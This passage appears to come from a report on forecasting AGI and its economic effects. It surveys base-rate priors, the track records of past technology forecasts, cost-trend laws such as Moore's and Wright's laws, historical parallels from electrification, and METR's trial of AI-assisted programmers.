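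The formula also determines how much failures lower the forecaster's estimate. In Davidson's usual version, a yearly chance of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure. A forecaster with strong prior evidence for 1/100 might lower the estimate only to 1/110 after the same century. Davidson found that reasonable changes to this setting moved his calendar-year forecast by less than two percentage points.

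The start date is also debatable. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the 4% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 years, and the forecast was about 3%.

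### Years, researchers or computing power

What counts as one attempt, or trial, matters more. A calendar year is the simplest option, but research effort has grown quickly, and success seems more likely in a year with thousands of researchers than in a year with dozens. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, and as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far.

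| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. Counting research instead of years doubles the central figure. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and 11% as the growth of AI research, based on the number of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about two and a half normal years. In a rough calculation, the 64 failed years become about 159, the next 16 become about 40, and the chance is 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The chance rises because the number of attempts still to come more than doubles, while the additional past failures matter little beside the 300.

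The computation figure involves more guesswork. Davidson had to decide how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of research, and chose five. His evidence was an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation, while total research roughly doubled once. If the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 billion, a ratio of five gives a 13% chance of AGI by then, a ratio of one gives 22% and a ratio of ten gives 8%.

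To combine the three definitions, Davidson gave each 30% of the weight and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI was most likely to arrive before 2020. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. That is the better figure to use now, though it may be a little low because his central case assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion. That looks small compared with what Anthropic alone has since committed to spend on computing.

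### What different reference classes imply

Davidson arrived at his starting chance of 1/300 by comparing AGI with four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the result of his formula for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, counting calendar years from 1956.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field, lowest reasonable figure | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
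| The same class, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the ambitious goals of research fields the most relevant class, because building AGI has been a central aim of AI research from the start. He lists 11 successes in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out every goal that a field never reached, so the median doesn't imply that AGI is due around 2031, 75 years after AI research began in 1956. His cautious estimate, a 25% chance of success in a century, is meant to correct for this omission.

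The second class checks the method. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, and each is given a generous starting chance, we should see a technological revolution every few years. We haven't, so the chances must be lower.

Davidson counts only two developments that transformed work and society, presumably the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two events in roughly 12,000 years is a rate of 1 in 6,000 per year, but he assumes that such events become more likely when technology advances faster, which raises his upper limit to 1 in 130 per year. Estimates based on the same two events can therefore differ by a factor of more than 40. The evidence from economic growth also conflicts. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that AI will change that rate soon. Yet several models fitted to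 much longer periods of world history predict that growth will speed up greatly this century.

The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, since AI Impacts recorded how long notable ones stayed open. They are also the least relevant, because proving a theorem isn't much like building a machine that can do every cognitive task.

### Sudden jumps in technology

A forecaster may also want to know how often technologies leap ahead of trend, since a leap could bring AGI much sooner than extrapolation implies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years, and 48 others caused smaller or less certain departures from trend.

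Counting jumps instead of events gives larger numbers. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, from the same 63 events. AI Impacts considers the number of events more interesting, because one invention can cause jumps in several trends and someone could define any number of similar trends.

The most famous case is nuclear weapons, the first of which equaled about 6,000 years of earlier progress, according to Discover magazine. Passenger travel across the Atlantic had at least seven jumps that each equaled more than ten years of earlier progress, and two of them equaled more than a century. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, so a great invention doesn't always cause a jump in the trend one would expect it to change.

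The share of technologies that make a huge leap is probably lower than ten in 37, because AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that already looked promising and offered the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives four in 50, or 8%, which the post says may be too high. The 8% covers each technology's whole history, so if those histories averaged a century, the rate would be less than 1% per decade.

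The size of a jump in years depends on how slow progress was before it. A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, which equals a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate if a technology doubles once a century, but only ten years if it doubles annually. AI's time horizons have been doubling more than once a year, so even a very impressive new model might count as a small jump. The study is a reason to give a sudden leap to AGI a low probability. It isn't a reason to rule out AGI soon, because fast progress could reach it without a leap.

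### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and there is no mathematical rule for choosing the right one, so forecasters can present their own opinions as lessons from history. Someone who expects AGI soon can compare it with flight or spaceflight, which serious engineers achieved within decades of trying, while a sceptic can compare it with alchemy, which people pursued for centuries without success.

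Some comparisons are easier to defend than others. Davidson would give alchemy a much earlier start date than AI and a higher chance of being impossible, since human brains prove that general intelligence can exist. But he admits that his choices are highly subjective and that reasonable people could differ from his starting chances by a factor of three or more. He also sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting forecast looked unreasonable, which is sensible but means that his opinion about the answer influenced the method.

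A reader raises a more basic objection in a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide. The reader argues that the method is useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" and no one could sensibly assign a probability to one. Treating 1957 as the most likely single year for AGI is certainly unrealistic. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, so that the chance of AGI starts low and then rises. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, his estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. The objection is therefore right about the early years, but it makes less difference to a forecast made after decades of research.

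Using several reference classes doesn't remove the subjectivity, but it limits how confident anyone can be from history alone. Davidson thought it hard to justify a starting chance below 1/3,000 or above 1/50. If each trial is a calendar year, that range gives a 0.3% to 8% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The most aggressive version in his tables, based on computation, gave 28% over sixteen years. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 70%, or at one in a million, therefore needs strong evidence about AI itself.

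Nobody knows whether the method gives accurate forecasts. Davidson proposed testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but left this for future research.

### Updating on what AI can do

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI hasn't arrived. That person would give the same forecast whether today's best AI could barely play draughts or was winning gold medals in mathematics. Those two situations call for different forecasts, so this one should be only a starting point.

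Knowledge of AI can lower the forecast. In 2021 Davidson thought the best systems were so far from AGI that the chance of AGI in the next few years should be lower than his formula gave. Knowing that several parts of the problem remain unsolved can lower the forecast much further. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but if two independent parts had each remained unsolved after 64 years of effort, the chance of solving both by then would be 4%, and for three parts it would be 0.8%. Independence is a very strong assumption. It implies that solving 997 of a thousand parts would be no reason to expect the last three to be easy, but in practice one advance in language models has improved AI at many tasks at once.

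Since 2021, AI has generally progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to raise the chance of AGI. In the formula, another year without AGI lowers the next year's chance, but only from 1/370 to 1/371. What AI learns to do in a year can change a reasonable forecast far more.

How much weight the base rate deserves depends on whether the things we can measure lead to AGI. Davidson notes that his method is of little use when people can track how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. If time horizons measure the distance to AGI in this way, the trend should largely replace the base rate. If they mainly measure skill at tasks that a computer can check, and we don't know how hard the rest of the problem is, the base rate still deserves considerable weight.

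Davidson's prior gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 80%. Leaving aside their different definitions, moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is 16 times as probable if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. Seven decades of AI research could plausibly supply that much, but a forecaster must avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, Davidson's 15% for 2036 already includes the expected growth in computation, so larger training runs alone are no reason to raise it.

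## How technology forecasts turned out outside AI

People have been predicting technologies other than AI for more than a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Several researchers have checked these predictions, and their results are some of the best evidence on how often long-range technology forecasts come true and whether experts' forecasts are more accurate than extrapolated trends.

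### Success rates from 14% to 76%

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel to judge how many had arrived. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked older predictions by Americans. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covered 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020, drawn from five 1990s sources, including a novel.

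| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges rate it, on average, at least a good prediction that came true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Events up to 10 years ahead | The event happens close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
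| Fye and colleagues | Events 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | A working system exists somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the spread comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti set only a deadline, so a weapon forecast for 2020 counted as a success even if it appeared in 2001, and one tested prototype in any country was enough. A forecaster who knows what engineers will build but not when would easily pass Kott and Perconti's test but often fail Fye's.

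The drop from 38% to 14% is more informative because the same researchers applied the same rule to both groups. Long forecasts did much worse even though they had a wider window, six years on each side for an event twenty years away.

The 76% overstates the forecasters' accuracy in other ways. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast, which they regard as a serious limitation. Their list also contains opposite predictions. One is that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy other aircraft, and another is that laser weapons won't be available on air or ground platforms. One of the two was very likely to be right whatever happened. The ten judges were civilian scientists working for the US Army, which also employed Kott and Perconti.

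Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks poor beside their own expectations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checked this reading against a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities of up to 83%. The main list must then have deserved more than 83%. Had they given each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been

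0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 baseline. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous about how far it was trying to predict anything. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell how hard the list was.

### Which technologies, which methods and which direction

Forecasts about information technology were more accurate than other forecasts in three of the four studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but couldn't explain why. Albright's explanation is that the cost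 of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could see what would become affordable. There was no similar trend for human hibernation, which was among the worst-rated forecasts.

Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate about *when* something would happen, while experts named more events that eventually happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study by Carie Mullins for the US defence department that reached very similar conclusions. Mullins was a co-author of Fye's study, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

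The studies disagree about the direction of error, partly because some of them could detect only one kind. Checking a list of expected innovations can only show that forecasters expected too much, because it doesn't count the innovations they left out. Fye and colleagues, who could measure errors in both directions, found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) compared the Hudson Institute's vision with what followed and concluded that the institute had expected far too much of materials, transport, medicine and daily life. A forecaster in 1966 would have expected too little only in electronics.

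Kay adds that the Hudson Institute made this mistake by assuming that the pace of earlier decades would continue. Extrapolation can therefore be too optimistic, especially when it extends a general impression of progress rather than a measured quantity.

### The quarrel over futurists

Famous futurists make bolder predictions than defence analysts, and people disagree widely about how to grade those predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, claims to have been right 86% of the time. He counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and includes another 12 that he says were off by only a year or two. An article repeating the 86% figure cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as its evidence. The software engineer Dan Luu graded that list and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

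Other graders' scores fall in between. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the 95 older predictions of human-level AI, asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. They marked about 42% true or weakly true. In a later exercise, volunteers gave the same marks to about a quarter of his predictions for 2019. The graders used different lists, so the percentages don't strictly contradict each other, but Kurzweil's own figure is the highest.

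Luu also scored other futurists harshly. From Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score. Holden Karnofsky was more favorable in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had commissioned a grading of three science-fiction writers, and thought Isaac Asimov did well, Robert Heinlein badly and Arthur C. Clarke in between. He saw no reason in this record to give up on long-range forecasting.

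Neither sample is random, and an accuracy percentage means little without some idea of how surprising the predictions were. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but attributes this mostly to Caplan making very conservative predictions and betting against people who made bad ones. Karnofsky's conclusion is reasonable about whether anyone can foresee anything fifty years ahead, but Luu's is the better guide to how far to trust a particular famous futurist.

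Luu's explanation of what went wrong is also more useful than the scores. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and within a decade would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from countries with lower life expectancy catching up. Kurzweil overstated the trend and then assumed it would accelerate. Extending the actual trend would have produced a much better forecast.

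The more accurate people in Luu's comparison knew their own industries in detail and had learned from earlier mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory, so this is weak evidence that expertise helps. Wise, with a much broader collection, found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

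Trend lines are easier to test than futurists, because a formula can't reinterpret its forecast afterwards. Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a general version, in which a technology's cost changes by a fixed percentage each year:

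*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the cost at the start and *t* is the number of years since. If the technology is improving, *μ* is negative. For solar panels, *μ* has been about −0.10 since 1980, so the cost fell by roughly 10% a year and halved every seven years.

Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on building aircraft, connects cost to experience instead of time:

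*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever made, and *x*₀ is that total at the start. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). With *b* = 0.32, this factor is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Moore's law and Wright's law make the same prediction as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If it grows 35% a year and *b* is 0.32, both predict that costs will fall by about 9% a year. If growth then slows to 10% a year, Moore's law still predicts a 9% fall, but Wright's law predicts only 3%. Investment can therefore speed up or slow down progress under Wright's law, whereas Moore's law implies that progress depends only on time.

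Researchers compare the laws by backtesting. They forecast from a past year using only the data available by then, and measure the error in the years that followed. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports much the same. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount, so past data barely show which law forecasts better.

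Farmer and Lafond backtested Moore's law on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made over 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, fitting each to just six years of data. In their model, the cost moves each year by its average rate plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost. The expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is then roughly proportional to

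*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that occur after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend at the outset, a mistake that grows as the forecaster extends the line.

With five yearly changes of past data (*m* = 5), the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. Using 16 yearly changes instead of five reduces the typical error at twenty years by a third.

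Actual errors were about 40% larger than this simple version implies, because one year of fast progress tends to follow another. But errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts. Progress was slightly slower than the longest-range forecasts predicted.

This lets a forecaster put a realistic error range on a trend line. In 2013 solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about 15 cents, but the full version of the formula gives a typical error of nearly a factor of three in either direction. Even after more than thirty years of falling prices, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

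### Experts against trend lines

The best-known comparison of experts with simple forecasting rules concerns politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did no better than someone who gave all three an equal chance, and they did worse than rules that extended the recent past. Most were forecasting a wide range of events, though, so an engineer who works on one technology might do better.

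Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared energy experts' past cost forecasts with actual costs in 2019. They did the same with forecasts they generated for the same starting years from four models using Moore's or Wright's law. For five of the six technologies, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were. The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

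In five of the six cases, the median forecasts from both the experts and the historical data were higher than the actual cost in 2019, so both underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that the experts had not anticipated and the historical data did not reflect.

They also collected 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models expected lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which manufacturers make in many identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe a wider pattern consistent with the narrow ranges in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, noting that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously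 overconfident.

Six technologies from one sector, over at most ten years, don't show that models always forecast more accurately. The researchers warn against that conclusion in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The same policies affected most of the six technologies, so the five underestimates are closer to a single surprise than to five independent ones.

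The most extreme underestimate came from people who had a good trend line and overrode it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, while the actual fall was 80%. A forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law was far closer.

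Many such models use Wright's law, but their builders add a minimum cost and limits on how quickly anyone can install panels. Solar power has repeatedly become cheaper than those minimums. The builders call their results projections rather than forecasts, but governments use them to plan. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar had already become that much cheaper in a decade.

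Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear costs had been rising, so here too the experts would have made better forecasts if they had taken the past trend seriously.

For wind power, the trend line would have failed too. In *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 leading experts in 2015 how much costs would fall. The median forecast was 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. By 2019, onshore costs had already fallen 28% to 36% from their 2014 level and offshore costs 28% to 49%, so the decline expected over fifteen years had taken about five. Costs were even below the level that the experts had given only a 10% chance.

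Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) suggests several reasons why wind costs fell faster than experts expected, including competitive auctions, bigger turbines and low interest rates. Onshore costs fell two to four times as much with each doubling of capacity as they had historically, so a forecaster using Wright's law would have been about as wrong as the experts. Some studies had found offshore costs rising before 2014, so a forecaster extending the trend would probably have predicted further rises, whereas the experts correctly predicted a fall.

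When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts started from the new, lower cost but still expected roughly the same percentage fall as before.

### When a trend line has enough to work on

These cases suggest that extrapolation is a good choice when someone has measured the same thing in the same unit for a long time and the forces behind the trend persist. Transistors meet both conditions. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the counts for the next four years all fell within the predicted range. Electricity is also easy to compare over time, because a kilowatt-hour is the same now as in 1970. Televisions are harder to compare because their quality has changed, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that such changes make some of their series harder to interpret.

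Extrapolation is of little use for a technology that is new or doesn't exist yet. Way and colleagues' forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate than those for solar and wind because the data covered a short period and were erratic. *The structure of technological learning* adds that, for electrolysers, equally defensible versions of Wright's law give materially different forecasts even with the same rate of learning. The versions differ, for instance, on whether experience in one region lowers costs in another.

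Experts are still useful here if they answer questions they know something about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that asks them how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than what it will cost. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time. Fye and colleagues' results would suggest a similar approach, in which people judge what kind of technology it is and researchers use data to estimate how fast it will progress.

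### How far AI resembles these cases

AI has some of the features that made other technologies predictable. It is an information technology, it depends on chips whose price has fallen for decades, and its test results have improved steadily. These are reasons to trust trend lines over the next few years more in AI than in most other fields.

Farmer and Lafond's work gives a rough idea of how errors grow with the length of the forecast. For the fastest-improving technologies in their data, the random yearly shock was about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. METR's series of AI time horizons covers about seven years. If those horizons behave in the same way, the full version of the formula gives a typical error of about ten months for a milestone one year away, two years for one three years away and five years for one ten years away. This applies the formula beyond the kind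 of data it was based on, since a time horizon isn't a cost and has grown faster than anything in the database improved. But METR's trend line missed by about a year in 2025 and early 2026, so the ten-month figure is at least realistic.

These error ranges assume that AI will keep behaving like an improving technology, but most technologies don't behave this way. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. Their database also includes only products with cost records, which excludes inventions that never worked. The good results for Moore's and Wright's laws therefore describe technologies that had already succeeded.

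This matters little for a forecast of next year's AI test scores, because AI has clearly been improving for years, but it matters a great deal for AGI, which has no record of costs over time and no known place on any other measured trend. In that respect AGI is more like an entry on Kahn and Wiener's list than like the price of a solar panel, so the success rates of 14% to 45% are more relevant. They aren't probabilities of AGI by a particular date, though, because they average over many inventions, some much easier than others.

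The difference between measured trends and new inventions also helps to explain why past forecasts were sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. Forecasters underestimated progress that was already fast, such as the fall in the cost of solar and wind power. They overestimated progress on things that barely existed, such as undersea colonies in 1967 or carbon capture machines in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts of AI fit this pattern fairly well. Panels have underestimated test scores, and company leaders have announced new kinds of machine too soon.

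Sceptics who cite Kahn and Wiener and enthusiasts who cite solar power are therefore both using real precedents, but neither precedent justifies moving every AI forecast by a fixed number of years. The solar precedent applies best to forecasts of the next point on an existing curve, while the Kahn and Wiener precedent applies best to claims that a certain point on the curve will be AGI.

Someone who forecasts a technology correctly can still be wrong about its effects. Among the predictions Wise collected, those about the effects of new technologies were significantly less accurate than those about the technologies themselves.

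## Forecasting AI's effects on work and the economy

AI's effects are harder to predict than its abilities, because most work combines tasks that AI does well with tasks that it doesn't. For example, hospitals still needed radiologists after software could read some scans well.

Suppose one task takes up a share *s* of the time needed to produce something, and AI makes that task *k* times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes

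1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. If programming takes 30% of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the gain is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. Making it a thousand times as fast hardly raises that figure. Someone who correctly predicted the tenfold improvement but assumed that output would rise tenfold too would be wrong by a factor of seven.

The formula assumes that people keep working in the same way. If they drop the slow steps or give them to AI too, the gain can be much larger. Economists' estimates differ widely depending on how much of the economy they expect AI to take over. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to perform few valuable tasks reliably in the near term, estimates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek has modelled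 an economy with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

Sceptics of a sudden economic transformation often cite the electrification of American factories. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power at the end of the century, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

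In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

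The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move production into cheaper single-storey buildings with overhead cranes. This required new buildings, cheap power from utilities, and architects and engineers who had learned how to design such factories. The old factories still worked, so owners often had good reason not to replace them until they wore out. Someone in 1900 who correctly predicted the spread of electric motors could still have expected the productivity gains twenty years too early.

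Reorganisation can even make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name, because the dip and the climb look like a J when plotted over time. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a month. The managers assign ten workers to redesign the firm's work around AI, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten are creating valuable new procedures and skills, but official statistics mostly don't count these as output. When the ten return to their old jobs, the redesigned firm makes 120 units a month, and measured productivity rises by a third from its low point.

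The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that a technology is useless. But productivity also falls when workers spend a year on a redesign that fails, so an enthusiast can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure. The explanation is more convincing if firms that reorganised early later outperform similar firms that didn't.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

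Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades." They argue that models can improve very quickly without people and organisations changing how they work any faster.

They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital has to find out how often a system fails on its own patients, train staff to notice the failures and settle who is liable, and regulators may require all of this before the hospital uses the system to treat anyone. AI may also have to learn some things on the job. Developers of self-driving cars had to drive millions of miles on public roads to discover rare situations that their software handled badly. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay,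 raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. If so, slow adoption would delay AGI itself as well as its effects.

AI reaches customers through computers they already own, whereas electricity required wires and new buildings. A company can start using a new model the day it is released. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) says students adopted AI rapidly partly because they could use it for free on devices they already had.

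A student can start using a chatbot without the college reorganising, but firms need time to restructure, as Anthropic also accepts despite its interest in rapid adoption. Because AI is delivered over the internet, firms don't have to wait for new wiring as factories did with electricity, but they still have to redesign how they work. The proportion of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted only 3.35% of American work hours in 2024.

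The stronger argument for fast diffusion is that AI could do some of the redesigning. Sarma and colleagues' fast case includes the possibility that AI will solve its own deployment bottlenecks. It could connect itself to a company's old software, write the training manual and prepare documents for the regulator, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories. An AI that could learn a job like a new employee might need hardly any redesign, since companies regularly hire people without changing the workplace.

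This argument depends on how capable AI becomes. Earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to how quickly today's AI systems will spread, because these systems need a lot of supervision, but a worse guide for AI that can do a whole job unaided. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so they should not infer from gradual effects that AI resembles past technologies.

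Clinical trials, court rulings and the construction of power lines would delay the effects of even very capable AI. Software companies have few such constraints and can test AI's work easily, so they will probably change first. Evidence from programming is therefore likely to make AI's spread look faster than it will be in most of the economy.

### METR's trial with programmers

Even in programming, experts have badly overestimated how much AI helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the evaluator METR, which recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

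The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

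| Forecast or result | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The experts had detailed information about the study, including which projects it covered, and could earn money for accurate forecasts, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged AI's effect and still did after using it for many hours.

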